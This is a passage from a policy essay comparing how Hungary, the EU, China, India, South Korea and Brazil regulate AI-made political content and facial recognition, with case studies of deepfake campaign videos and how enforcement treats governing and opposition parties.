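Fidesz had a rule for marchers but did not regulate its own campaign videos. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, notes that Hungary has no comprehensive rules on AI in political communication. The EU's duty to label deepfakes came too late for the election, starting in August 2026, less than four months after Hungarians voted. The EU had set that date for all its members in 2024, so Fidesz was not responsible for the timing, but it had the votes to pass a Hungarian law earlier.

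Political Capital's *Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, an EU-funded study by a Budapest research institute, found that Fidesz-aligned actors made the overwhelming majority of the campaign's AI content. Their main message was that the opposition Tisza party would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine. In the video that caused the most outrage, a young girl waits for her father to come home from war, and he is captured and executed. Two Fidesz Facebook pages posted it and got 714,000 and 842,000 views. Other posts showed Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, as a puppet of Ukraine's president and the head of the European Commission. Pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "Tisza programme" that included extra taxes on pets. A tabloid repeating claims about Tisza's austerity plans went to every household even after a court had ruled them false, according to Krekó and colleagues.

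Political Capital surveyed 1,000 adults by telephone in late March 2026. Of those who used social media, 73 per cent had seen AI-made political content that they considered manipulative. Among people who had seen deepfakes, 37 per cent had at some point mistaken one for real, and 52 per cent said they had been unsure. The real share fooled is probably higher, because some people will not have realised that they were deceived.

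Tisza won the election on 12 April with 55.8 per cent of the domestic party-list vote and 141 of the 199 seats, ending Orbán's 16 years in power. Fidesz won 36.3 per cent and 52 seats.

Political Capital concludes that the videos mostly reinforced what Fidesz voters already believed. In its survey, which supports this, 78 per cent of government supporters accepted that Ukraine and the West were trying to draw Hungary into the war, while 62 per cent of the whole population rejected it. Another survey found that the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 per cent in 2025 to 29 per cent in 2026, during the months when Fidesz was trying hardest to frighten them. But nobody can say how Fidesz would have done without the videos, which might have kept wavering supporters from leaving.

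The election result is weak evidence that voters punished Fidesz for using AI. Since 90 per cent of those surveyed called such use in politics entirely unacceptable, most Fidesz voters must have agreed, and they voted for the party anyway. Jungherr and colleagues similarly found that party supporters in the United States objected to their party's deceptive use of AI without liking the party any less. In June 2025, before the AI campaign reached its height, 42 per cent of Hungarians already expected Tisza to win, while 38 per cent expected a Fidesz victory.

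By Ginsburg's insurance argument, Fidesz should have turned to neutral rules at that point, because a party likely to lose should want limits on its successor. It didn't, perhaps because it still expected to win. According to Political Capital, the party came to believe its own claims that victory was inevitable, and polls by friendly firms reassured it.

### What has changed since

Magyar's government took office in May 2026 with a two-thirds majority and inherited the power to use facial recognition on people suspected of petty offences. The interior minister, Gábor Pósfai, said that Pride must be possible but that changing the assembly laws was not an immediate priority, according to Brussels Signal's *Hungary new government backs Budapest Pride* (2026). In June police authorised and protected the march, although the law banning it was still in force. This was forbearance in Holland's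 sense, because the police could have enforced the ban and a later government could order them to. Prosecutors also dropped charges against Karácsony and Géza Buzás-Hábel, but the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, insisted that the assembly law itself had to change.

The EU's highest court ruled in April that Hungary's 2021 child protection law broke EU law. On 13 October the Hungarian parliament voted 139 to 51 to remove the law's passages on homosexuality and transgender identity (Ellerton, 2026, *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law*). This removes the main ground for banning Pride, but it would not by itself end the police's wider power to use facial recognition, which doesn't depend on the child protection law.

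A new government has a reason to leave such a power alone, since it can now use it. A more innocent explanation is that a government that has just replaced a 16-year regime has a great deal to do. Magyar also avoided the subject of LGBT rights during the campaign. The two explanations will be easier to tell apart if parliament amends the assembly law, because it will then have to decide openly whether to keep the cameras.

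### The Commission's own targeted campaign

The Commission has used personal data to influence a political debate. In 2022 it proposed a law, which opponents call "chat control", that could force messaging services to scan private messages for images of child abuse. In September 2023 its home affairs department paid to promote posts on X to people in the Netherlands, whose government was among the sceptics.

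According to noyb, the Austrian privacy group that filed the complaint, the department targeted the posts partly by excluding users interested in terms such as "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Giorgia Meloni", "Christian" or "#Qatargate", which refers to a corruption scandal in the European Parliament. Few of these terms describe a user's own politics, but together they filter out much of the right and many critics of the EU. Because EU law treats political opinions as sensitive data, the Commission needed the users' explicit consent or some other legal basis, and it had neither.

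In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the independent authority that oversees EU institutions, found the campaign unlawful. It held the Commission responsible for the targeting, even though X's software carried it out. It issued only a reprimand because the Commission had already stopped. The Commission said it had noted the decision and would assess it, according to Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024).

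At the time of the campaign, the Commission was also asking governments and the Parliament to restrict this kind of targeting through the political advertising law it had proposed in 2021. This looks more like poor coordination than strategy, with one department writing a rule while another ignored an existing one. The Commission never tried to exempt itself, and its supervisor enforced the law against it, though mildly.

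### Political advertising without a security exemption

The political advertising regulation, in full force since October 2025, binds both parties and public bodies. It requires political advertisements to be labelled and to disclose who paid for them. Online sponsors may target people only with data those people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising. Nobody may build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions or religion. The rules also cover advertisements designed to influence legislation, so the Commission's Dutch campaign would probably be covered.

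Governments that had fought for their police in one law thus accepted limits on their own parties in another. Both results make sense given who benefits from each tool. Live facial recognition helps whoever runs the state, so most governments had a similar interest in it. The parties that buy the most targeted advertising benefit most from it, so parties that bought less had good reason to restrict it, and the limits would also bind the governing parties' rivals. Member states also decide such laws by qualified majority, so a single government can't veto them, however much its party would lose.

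In the first nine months of 2025, Fidesz, government agencies and their allies spent €9.2 million on political advertisements on Google and Meta, 87 per cent of all such spending in Hungary, according to Political Capital. Both companies then stopped selling political advertisements throughout the EU because they considered its new rules on political advertising unworkable. Fidesz lost most of its paid reach about six months before the election.

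The governments that passed the law had written rules for political advertisements and hadn't planned for the two largest sellers to respond by refusing to carry any. The withdrawal also hurt small parties, since a new party with little press coverage may need paid advertisements more than a governing party does. But Political Capital judges that it made the campaign in Hungary more competitive.

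It also gave Fidesz's allies a reason to use more AI. They set up new pages just for advertising and relaunched ads soon after the platforms removed them. Videos with fictional scenes and no recognisable politicians got past the filters more easily, and AI made such scenes cheap to produce.

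## China and India: rules that bind the public more than the state

China and India have both written detailed rules on AI-made content and enforce them, whereas Hungary's Fidesz wrote none for its own AI-made videos. But many of the officials who apply the rules in both countries answer to the party that benefits from an exception. The Communist Party of China faces no election it could lose, while India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) does, and Indian courts sometimes rule against it. Comparing the two countries therefore gives some idea of what difference elections and courts make.

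### What China requires of everyone else

China's rules on "deep synthesis", its term for AI-made text, sound and images, took effect in January 2023. Companies that offer such tools must verify each user's identity, screen what users ask for and what the software produces, and clearly label anything likely to mislead the public, such as a swapped face or a cloned voice. If a tool edits somebody's face or voice, the company must prompt the user to get that person's consent. Nobody may use the tools to make fake news or to damage the country's image. In May 2023 police in Gansu province detained a man surnamed Hong and accused him of using ChatGPT to write a false story that a train crash had killed nine people.

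Labelling rules that took effect in China in September 2025 added a requirement that each AI-made file carry hidden data identifying the company whose software made it, alongside the visible or audible notice. Social media platforms must look for this data and tell viewers when content is, or may be, AI-made. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the company has to keep a record for at least six months. Since companies also know who their users are, the police can probably use this system to trace many videos back to the people who made them, including anonymous critics.

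Neither set of rules exempts the government, but it hardly needs an exemption. A video that praises the leadership is unlikely to count as damaging the country's image, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which led the drafting, is also an office of the Communist Party. If a state newspaper published an unlabelled deepfake, anyone who complained would be asking one part of the Party to punish another.

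China's facial recognition rules, in force since June 2025, leave room for state use more openly. A business needs a specific purpose and a person's separate consent to process their face. It must offer another way of proving identity, and it may not put the technology in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets. Any organisation that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities. Equipment in public places must be necessary for public security, a condition the police can meet but most shops cannot. The 2021 data protection law also lets state bodies process personal data without consent where their legal duties require it, and they need not tell people if that would impede those duties.

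Two other features of the rules look like concessions to industry. The rules don't apply to companies that process faces for research or to train algorithms. A 2023 draft would have banned software that infers a person's ethnicity, religion or social class from their face, but the final version dropped the ban. This helped companies that sell such software more than the police, who gained little because the draft had already exempted national and public security.

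### Companies that work for the state

The Chinese state leaves much of its online persuasion to companies. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), the Party concluded that controlling online discussion required technology on a scale its own institutions couldn't provide. For-profit firms now supply censorship, surveillance and propaganda.

GoLaxy, discussed earlier for its files on members of Congress and its campaigns against Taiwan, is the best-documented example. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, a computer scientist and a political economist at Vanderbilt University, made 399 pages of its internal documents public. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). Its main product is the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. In an article reproduced by the AI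 Incident Database, Goldstein and Benson wrote that the company can mine people's social media profiles and produce customised content that "feels authentic, adapts in real-time and avoids detection".

Some of this may be salesmanship. Benson told The Record that he was very sceptical at first and needed more time with the files. GoLaxy denies being affiliated with any government agency or giving technical support to Beijing's activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). Defense One notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control, although researchers found signs in the documents that the company had worked with senior intelligence, Party and military bodies. The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab has since analysed the whole set of documents, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered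 surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

The labelling rules exist to prevent what is reportedly GoPro's selling point, that readers can't tell they are dealing with software. Running GoPro without labels on a Chinese platform would seem to break those rules. They probably wouldn't apply if GoLaxy ran it on X, which China blocks, because they cover internet services inside the country. Police detained the man in Gansu over one false story, but nothing in the published accounts of GoLaxy suggests that a Chinese regulator ever objected to its product.

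Another leak concerns domestic surveillance. Geedge Networks sells network monitoring and censorship systems similar to China's "Great Firewall". According to OODA Loop's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show*, Vanderbilt researchers say the company is developing AI tools that use location data, among other sources, to identify people who might pose a political risk to the government. The documents describe products under development, so they don't establish that any police force uses these products.

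### Buying facial recognition after protests

Leaks show what companies offer, and purchases by local police can show when officials want those products and whether they work. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether unrest leads Chinese authorities to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether the contracts make the suppliers more innovative.

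They took their record of unrest from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. It contained 9,267 events in China between 2014 and 2020. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott. For purchases, they searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 between public security bodies and facial recognition companies. They then compared prefectures, which are cities with their surrounding areas, quarter by quarter:

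AI purchases(i, t+1) = β × unrest(i, t) + γ(i) + α(t) + controls + error

Here i is the prefecture and t is the quarter. The term γ(i) accounts for anything constant about a place, such as a long tradition of protest, and α(t) for anything that changed across the whole country at once. β then measures the link between unusual unrest in a prefecture and that prefecture's purchases in the next quarter. The controls include local income, population and tax revenue.

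A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest, about 18 more events in a quarter, led to roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. That is an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest and jumped just after it. The same places bought more high-resolution cameras, and police forces that had bought the software later hired fewer officers, with a larger share in desk jobs.

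A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China, local rain or thunder affects whether a city has unrest too, but a thunderstorm gives the police no separate reason to buy facial recognition three months later. Counting only the unrest that weather could predict, they found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38.

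They used the same idea to test whether the technology works. Weather that favours unrest produced less of it where police already had more facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in the software reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, and the combination of software and cameras reduced it by more than half. Cameras alone made no difference. Facial recognition used by banks, hospitals and schools had no reliable effect either, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect well-run, modern cities.

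The suppliers did well too. Two years after its first police contract in a restive prefecture, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and about five of the ten were for commercial customers. These companies were also roughly three times as likely to start exporting as companies whose first contract came from another kind of government body in a similarly restive place, though few companies exported at all.

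The finding that facial recognition dampens unrest is the weakest of the three. In two of the four versions of the test, it is statistically significant only by a loose standard. The contracts also don't show how the police used what they bought. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the political motive from the timing, so some purchases after protests may have been for catching thieves. Censorship could also explain the apparent drop in unrest, since officials who buy surveillance software may also be better at suppressing news. The researchers reply that results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors presumably treat differently, and that their counts match those from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster outside the censors' reach.

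The study doesn't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI, and its data end before chatbots became widely available. But it identifies a benefit the state would lose if it strictly limited police use of facial recognition. It also suggests why Callander's race between regulator and industry may hardly arise in this sector. If the state is a major customer and both sides want the police to keep buying, the state has little reason to fear that facial recognition companies will grow too strong to regulate.

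### India's labels and deadlines

India has regulated AI in elections through advisories from its Election Commission, the constitutional body that runs national and state elections. In May 2024 the Commission told parties to take down deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. In January 2025 it told them to label AI-made campaign material, and that October it required the label to fill at least a tenth of the screen. These advisories formally bind all parties but carry no fines of their own.

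The Commission repeated the requirements during the state elections of April 2026. LatestLY (2026) reports the Commission's statement that it had acted on more than 11,000 misleading or unlawful posts since 15 March, by removing them, opening police cases or publishing rebuttals. Babushahi's *Political Parties to remove fake content on social media platforms* (2026) reports that it had also dealt with 310,393 complaints through its app for reporting campaign violations, 96 per cent of them within 100 minutes. The Commission therefore doesn't lack capacity, at least during an election. The totals don't show which parties' posts it acted on.

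India tightened its rules for platforms on 10 February 2026 by amending the Information Technology Rules. Platforms must now ensure that AI-made content is labelled. They must also remove unlawful content within three hours of a court or government order, down from 36, according to LexisNexis' *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated, deepfake content* (2026). The rules also cover the governing party's videos, but a ministry can issue a removal order itself, while an opposition party has to persuade an official or a judge to issue one. Three hours leaves a platform little time to check whether an order is lawful, and a platform that refuses one can lose legal protection, so it is usually safest to comply.

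India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 favours the state more directly. The central government may exempt any state agency from the whole Act on grounds that include security, public order and friendly relations with other countries. The exemption also covers data that the agency passes to the central government. Unlike the EU's exemption for systems used "exclusively" for national security, this one can cover everything an agency does. No court or independent body has to approve it.

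### "Assam without BJP"

On 15 September 2025 the BJP's branch in Assam, a north-eastern state with a large Muslim minority, posted an AI-made video on X called "Assam without BJP". The 36-second video showed Muslims taking over the state after a BJP defeat. It closed with the words "90% Muslim population" and a plea to "choose your vote carefully", according to Scroll's *Congress accuses Assam BJP of ‘spreading venom’ through AI-generated video* (2025). An election for a regional council was a week away, and the state election was due the next spring. The video had about 4.6 million views by the time it reached the Supreme Court, Bar and Bench reported.

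Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, analysed 100 of the branch's posts and found that the communal ones often drew the most views, so the party had a reason to continue. BJP leaders in Assam said the video was about illegal immigrants who were changing the state's population. Illegal immigration from Bangladesh is a long-standing issue in Assam, and a party may campaign on it, but the video's closing figure counted Muslims, not illegal immigrants, and most Muslims in Assam are Indian citizens.

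Indian election law forbids promoting enmity between religious communities in connection with an election. The Wire (2025) noted that the Election Commission had not responded to the video, and the Commission had still not acted when the case reached the Supreme Court about three weeks later. Supriya Shrinate of Congress, the main national opposition party, had publicly asked the chief election commissioner whether he would remain a "mute spectator". Northeast Now's *Assam Congress AI video complaint against BJP* reports that Congress in Assam complained to the police, naming the state BJP's president and social media convener. Sabrang India's *Manufactured Realities* reports that the party also wrote to the State Election Commission.

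The Election Commission has a partial excuse. Its code of conduct for parties applies only once it has announced an election, and it didn't announce the Assam state election until March 2026. A separate state body runs the regional council election. But the Commission could still have criticised the video or referred it to the police, and it had issued an advisory on AI-made campaign material in January 2025.

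The journalist Qurban Ali and the lawyer Anjana Prakash, who already had a hate speech case before the Supreme Court, asked it to order the video's removal. In October the court asked X, the Assam government and the central government to respond, and set the next hearing for 27 October. According to Supreme Today's *Hate Speech and Regulation of AI-Generated Content*, the application relied on the court's earlier orders in the same case directing police to open hate speech cases without waiting for a complaint.

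According to Arora's *Hate Speech Before the Supreme Court*, the judges indicated on 20 January 2026 that they would close every case in the group except one about a crime against a Muslim cleric. On 29 April they held that existing criminal law was sufficient and that courts could not create offences or force parliament to legislate. Bar and Bench's *From 'goli maro' speeches to 'corona jihad'* summarises the reasons in seven of the disputes and doesn't mention the AI video. The request to remove the video apparently ended with the case it belonged to, seven months after the post and without a ruling on the video's content.

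The judges also held that police could not be in contempt for failing to open a case on their own initiative if nobody had told them about the matter. That reasoning wouldn't apply to the Assam video, because Congress had complained to the police. But the Assam police answer to the state government, which the BJP ran.

On 7 February 2026 the branch went further and posted an AI-made video of the chief minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, shooting at men in skullcaps. This time the party deleted the post and sacked a co-convener of its social media team, according to Newslaundry's *Can’t vilify any community through speeches, memes, cartoons* (2026). When petitioners asked the Supreme Court to act against Sarma over hate speech, the judges sent them to the high court in Assam and called their approach a "calculated" effort to "demoralise high courts", The Wire reported. On 26 February the high court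 asked Sarma to respond but declined to order an immediate halt to such statements, according to NewsDrum.

### How the authorities treated opposition videos

Five days before the first Assam video, the Bihar branch of Congress posted an AI-made clip of Prime Minister Narendra Modi dreaming that his late mother scolded him about his politics. It was also 36 seconds long, and it carried the words "AI GENERATED" (Kumar, *Remove AI-generated video of PM, his mother*, 2025). Delhi's police, who answer to the central government, opened a case within three days, according to Scroll. Within a week, the high court in Patna had ordered Congress to remove the clip (Rediff, *HC orders Cong to take down AI video of Modi*, 2025).

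| Video | Posted by | First official step | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of Congress leaders putting eggs in a nest, 4 May 2024 | BJP, Karnataka | Election Commission ordered its removal within four days | The post disappeared from X |
| Modi's mother in a dream, 10 September 2025 | Congress, Bihar | Police opened a case after three days | High court ordered removal after seven days |
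| "Assam without BJP", 15 September 2025 | BJP, Assam | Supreme Court asked for responses after about three weeks | Court closed the wider case after seven months |
| Modi talking with the industrialist Gautam Adani, 17 December 2025 | Congress | Court ordered removal after one day | Court named four Congress leaders in its order |
| Chief minister shooting at men in skullcaps, 7 February 2026 | BJP, Assam | High court asked for responses to wider petitions after 19 days | The party had already deleted it |

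Five videos that made the news are not a fair sample, and the law explains some of the difference. Both Congress videos showed identifiable people, who have stronger legal claims than a religious community does. The Hitavada's *Gujarat court orders Cong to remove deepfake video of Modi and Adani* (2025) reports that Adani's company brought the December case itself, as a civil defamation suit. The Patna petitioners also went to a local high court, while Ali and Prakash went to the Supreme Court with a case already several years old.

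These differences explain the police response less well. Inciting hatred against a religious community is a crime in India, and police could have investigated the Assam video as readily as the Bihar video, which insulted the prime minister's mother. The Assam video was arguably more dangerous, since it could lead to violence against people outside politics, while the Bihar video was a labelled joke about the country's most powerful man.

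The Karnataka case is the best evidence against simple favouritism. The Election Commission ordered the BJP to remove a cartoon that JURIST's *India ruling party deletes X post targeting Muslims after Election Commission order* (2024) describes as targeting Muslims. But it acted during a national election, when its powers were at their widest, and the post came down only after Karnataka had finished voting. Police in Karnataka, which Congress governed, had opened a case against BJP leaders. In both places, the police moved quickly against the party their own government opposed.

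In *Modi govt's hypocrisy on AI*, the Indian National Congress says its labelled satirical videos have continued to draw removal orders from the central IT ministry and from police in four states that it describes as BJP-ruled. The party is not neutral, and some of the videos may have broken the law. But its complaint is consistent with the rules, which let both the ministry and those police forces demand a removal without going to court.

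Politicians don't always use this power. In September 2026 an Instagram account posted a labelled AI video of V.D. Satheesan, Kerala's Congress chief minister, dancing with electricity workers during a power shortage, which drew millions of views. Satheesan joked that he danced better than the film star Mohanlal, then asked how the law should treat such creations, according to Open Magazine's *Keralam chief minister VD Satheesan Never Danced* (2026). Whether such a video stays online therefore depends partly on how the politician it mocks reacts.

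### The reasons the governments give

The stated aims of China's rules are to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights, and the danger to the public is real. In 2023 a fraudster in Inner Mongolia used a face-swapping tool in a video call to pose as a businessman's friend and take 4.3 million yuan (about $600,000) from him. Labels and identity checks make such frauds somewhat harder. The danger of fraud explains why the government wrote rules for companies and users, but not why the state's own contractors should be free to deceive people.

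Indian officials fear that deepfakes will overwhelm voters before the seven state elections due in 2027. *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls* (Nanjappa, 2026) quotes one official as saying that hostile groups might go from five or ten fake videos a day to between 100 and 150 to exhaust fact-checkers. Another worried about rural voters, who often get videos through WhatsApp, where officials find them harder to get removed. These are good reasons for a short removal deadline, since a false video can do its damage in a day. They apply equally to a governing party's videos, but the officials spoke of "anti-national elements" at home and abroad.

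When India's parliament debated the data protection law in 2023, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, asked whether police should need a suspect's consent to investigate him. They shouldn't, but the Act has a separate exception for investigating crimes, so his argument doesn't justify a power to exempt an agency from the whole Act, including the duty to keep people's data secure.

### Who can object, and with what success

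Chinese citizens have had some success against companies. Guo Bing, a law lecturer in Hangzhou, sued a wildlife park that had told its annual pass holders to scan their faces for entry, and in 2021 a court ordered the park to delete his data. The 2025 rule that businesses must offer an alternative to facial recognition would now protect visitors like him. A person whom the police track after a protest has no comparable remedy, because Chinese courts cannot strike down national regulations and work under the Party's leadership, and the data protection law exempts much of what the police do. The public learned about GoLaxy from a leak to foreign researchers.

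Indians have more ways to object, and some have won. In 2023 the government gave itself the power to set up a unit that could mark online reports about its own work as fake. Platforms that kept those reports up would then risk losing legal protection. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others sued, and the Bombay High Court struck the rule down in September 2024. The Supreme Court also told Meta to restore the Gujarat pages of the Aam Aadmi Party, another opposition party, which Meta had suspended over film clips shortly before local elections in 2026. The party had to remove objectionable material, according to LiveLaw. But in September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the online portal through which officials send it removal orders.

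Kamra persuaded a court that the government should not have a power. Those who objected to the Assam video needed officials to use a power they already had, and the Supreme Court was much less willing to help them. Petitioners in the hate speech cases complained that state authorities were reluctant to enforce the law, according to the Supreme Court Observer (2026). The judges mostly sent them back to the police and magistrates. Indian courts can thus stop the government from widening its control more easily than they can make police who are friendly to it enforce the law.

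In the invented example of two parties, a government prefers selective enforcement when it feels safe and the penalty for it is low, which describes China well. The BJP's position is less clear. It shortened the removal deadline to three hours in 2026, although it had lost its outright majority in 2024 and governs with allies. A cautious party in that position might want narrower powers in case its opponents inherit them. Either the BJP expects to stay in office for some time, or it values quick removals enough to risk having them used against it, as they already were against its leaders in Karnataka.

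## South Korea, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Spain: where rules were made or sought

If governments leave AI manipulation tools alone because they benefit from them, the cases where someone did act need explaining. South Korea's legislature banned deepfakes from election campaigns, courts in Brazil and Indonesia set limits, and Pakistan's election commission has proposed some. In Spain, ministers condemned an opposition party for using the tools against them. Such rules don't always restrain the people in power. Presidents and ministers are tempting subjects for deepfakes, so a ban can protect them as much as it protects voters.

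### South Korea

South Korea's best-known campaign deepfake was made with its subject's approval. In December 2021, when Yoon Suk-yeol, the presidential candidate of the conservative opposition People Power Party, opened his campaign headquarters, the party played a video of an AI double that copied his voice, accent and choice of words. The party planned to show more clips on vehicle-mounted screens in places Yoon couldn't visit, according to The Korea Times (2021). The double could also be ruder than a candidate would dare to be. South China Morning Post's *Is South Korean the world's first official deepfake candidate?* reports that it called the sitting president "Moon Ding Dong" and Yoon's main rival, Lee Jae-myung, "Lee Ding Dong". Yoon won in March 2022 by less than one percentage point.

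By late 2023 Yoon was president, but the opposition Democratic Party had a majority in the National Assembly. The parties at first disagreed sharply about how much of the technology to restrict. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee*, they compromised on a ban for the 90 days before an election and compulsory labels the rest of the time, and a subcommittee approved the bill unanimously. The full Assembly passed it on 20 December.

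South Korea's law, in the English version that Open Net Korea (2025) quotes, bans anyone from making, editing, distributing, showing or posting AI-made sounds, images or video for campaigning if they are hard to tell from reality. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won, about $37,000. The ban applies even if the person shown has agreed. Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned* described the bill as the end of campaigns like Yoon's.

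Yoon's party, which had made the most of the technology, voted for the ban. It didn't have enough votes to block the bill, but Yoon could have vetoed it, as he had vetoed other opposition bills that year. He had little personal reason to, since a South Korean president may serve only one term. His party was heading for a general election in April 2024, which it lost heavily, so the vote fits the idea that parties want neutral rules when they expect to lose. Fear of being targeted by deepfakes explains the vote about as well. The Korea Times (2024), which credits the ban to bipartisan support, describes a YouTube deepfake in which the party's interim leader, Han Dong-hoon, appeared to liken liberals to gangsters.

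The authorities were slow to use the law. During the presidential campaign of spring 2025, after Yoon had lost office for declaring martial law, anyone could make a realistic campaign-style deepfake in under two minutes. Police had not yet indicted anybody under the ban, according to Asia News Network's *Deepfakes cast shadow over South Korea's presidential election*, though they said they could also use defamation law. In May the National Election Commission filed its first complaint. The accused had allegedly published 35 posts of pictures showing candidates in prison uniforms in jail cells, and ten YouTube videos in which AI-made newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates, according to Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*. The pictures showed both main candidates, Lee and the conservative Kim Moon-soo, which counts against the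 suspicion that the commission was protecting one side.

In December 2025 a local branch of the commission fined two people 5 million won (about $3,400) each. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes the fines as the first enforcement of the rules. They were presumably for missing labels, since the next election was more than five months away and the 90-day ban had not begun. By February 2026, ahead of the June local elections, a candidate had faced a police report over a deepfake for the first time, according to OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026).

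By then Lee, the target of the "Ding Dong" jokes, was president. In April 2026 his prime minister, Kim Min-seok, promised strict enforcement and the maximum penalties for deepfakes and fake news during elections (OECD's *South Korean Government Cracks Down on AI-Generated Deepfake Election Content* (2026)). Critics have reason to worry when a head of government threatens prison for "fake news" weeks before a vote, even though the election commission is independent of the cabinet.

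Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, asked the Constitutional Court in October 2025 to strike down the ban. Verfassungsblog (2024) had already grouped it with laws against false news in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and called such provisions blanket bans. The complaint shows how the law can reach critics. People accused of posting pictures of a politician behind bars, an old form of political cartoon, face a possible prison sentence. The commission would answer that a cartoon doesn't look like a news photograph. That is a fair distinction, but satirists have to guess in advance how realistic an image can be before it breaks the law.

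### Brazil

Brazil's national rules came from its Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs elections, decides disputes about them and issues binding instructions before each vote. In May 2023, the lower house of Congress postponed a vote on a broad bill about online platforms, and it never passed such a bill. Santano (2025), in *Uma aproximação ao uso de inteligência artificial nas eleições brasileiras*, attributes the court's decision to act to this lack of a federal law.

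AI was being used in Brazilian politics before there were electoral rules on it. In December 2023 people in Manaus, the largest city in the Amazon, shared a recording in which the mayor, David Almeida, seemed to insult the city's teachers. He said it was a fake, and federal police investigated. Two months later, on 27 February 2024, the Superior Electoral Court approved its first rules on AI, in time for that October's municipal elections.

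Campaigns in Brazil must clearly disclose, in material of every kind, any use of AI to create, replace, merge or omit images or sounds, or to change their speed (TSE 2024, Article 9-B). The rules ban deepfakes of a person, whether they help or hurt a candidate, even if that person consents. Yoon's double would therefore be illegal throughout a campaign. According to Congresso em Foco, chatbots and avatars must identify themselves as artificial, and a campaign may not use one to simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. That covers the chatbot posing as a volunteer, which American federal law does not regulate. A candidate who breaks the deepfake ban can be barred from standing or, if already elected, lose the seat.

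The court can enforce these rules itself, because Brazil's electoral judges hear complaints from rival campaigns throughout the campaign season and can order a post removed within a day or so. Unlike the people who objected to the Assam video, it doesn't have to wait for a police force that answers to a governor.

For the 2026 general election the court went further. Resolution 23.755, of 2 March 2026, forbids anyone to publish, repost or pay to promote new AI-made content in the days close to the vote if it uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or other public figure. O Popular (2026) reports that the ban covers unpaid as well as paid posts. The last days matter because a candidate can answer a fake in September but not one that appears the night before people vote. The ban also catches harmless material, such as a labelled joke about a senator.

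These rules don't look like a favour to the government. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's party didn't write them, and they bind its campaigns as tightly as anyone's. The court's judges also rotate, so a party that tried to use the court against its rivals could not count on friendly judges at the next election. Cármen Lúcia, who drafted the 2024 rules, presided over the court after that year's municipal campaign began to take shape. The next Supreme Court justice in line to preside was Kassio Nunes Marques, whom Lula's predecessor and opponent, Jair Bolsonaro, had appointed.

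The stronger objection concerns the judges' power. The court writes the rules, decides who broke them and partly defines what is true, since the 2024 resolution lets judges use information on the electoral courts' own website to assess how careful a candidate was with facts. Bolsonaro's supporters have long accused the court of censorship, and in June 2023 it barred him from office until 2030 for attacking the voting system without evidence. The accusers are partisan, but they have at least one good example. In October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off, the court ordered a film company, Brasil Paralelo, to hold back a documentary about the stabbing of Bolsonaro until after the vote, though nobody had yet seen the film. Lúcia voted for the order while calling it exceptional. The order predated the AI rules and had nothing to do with deepfakes, but the same court enforces those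 rules.

Some lawyers also argue that the court contradicted a statute. Brazil's 2014 internet law made platforms liable for a user's post only if they disobeyed a court order to remove it. The 2024 resolution makes them liable during an election, even without a court order, if they fail to immediately remove certain material, including unlabelled AI content. The Supreme Court loosened the 2014 law's court-order requirement in 2025, which weakens this objection, but that change also came from a court.

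Civil society groups that support regulation are also uneasy. In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) find both important advances and problems in the latest version of the rules. The writers, from organisations that defend free expression and study the internet, expected AI to add to older campaign problems such as disinformation and the use of algorithms to target messages.

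### Indonesia

In Indonesia's presidential election of February 2024, the side that used AI most visibly won with about 58 per cent of the vote. Its candidate was Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and a former general whom human rights groups accuse of abuses in the 1990s. His running mate was Gibran Rakabuming Raka, the son of the outgoing president, Joko Widodo. Their campaign covered the country with AI-made cartoons of the two men as chubby, smiling figures, and young voters began calling Prabowo *gemoy*, or cuddly. Golkar, a party in his coalition, also circulated a deepfake of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, urging people to vote for the party.

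The cartoons were not deepfakes, because nobody could mistake them for photographs. They could still mislead in a looser sense by giving a candidate with a frightening reputation a new personality, which would otherwise have taken a lot of advertising to build. Nobody has measured how many votes the cartoons won.

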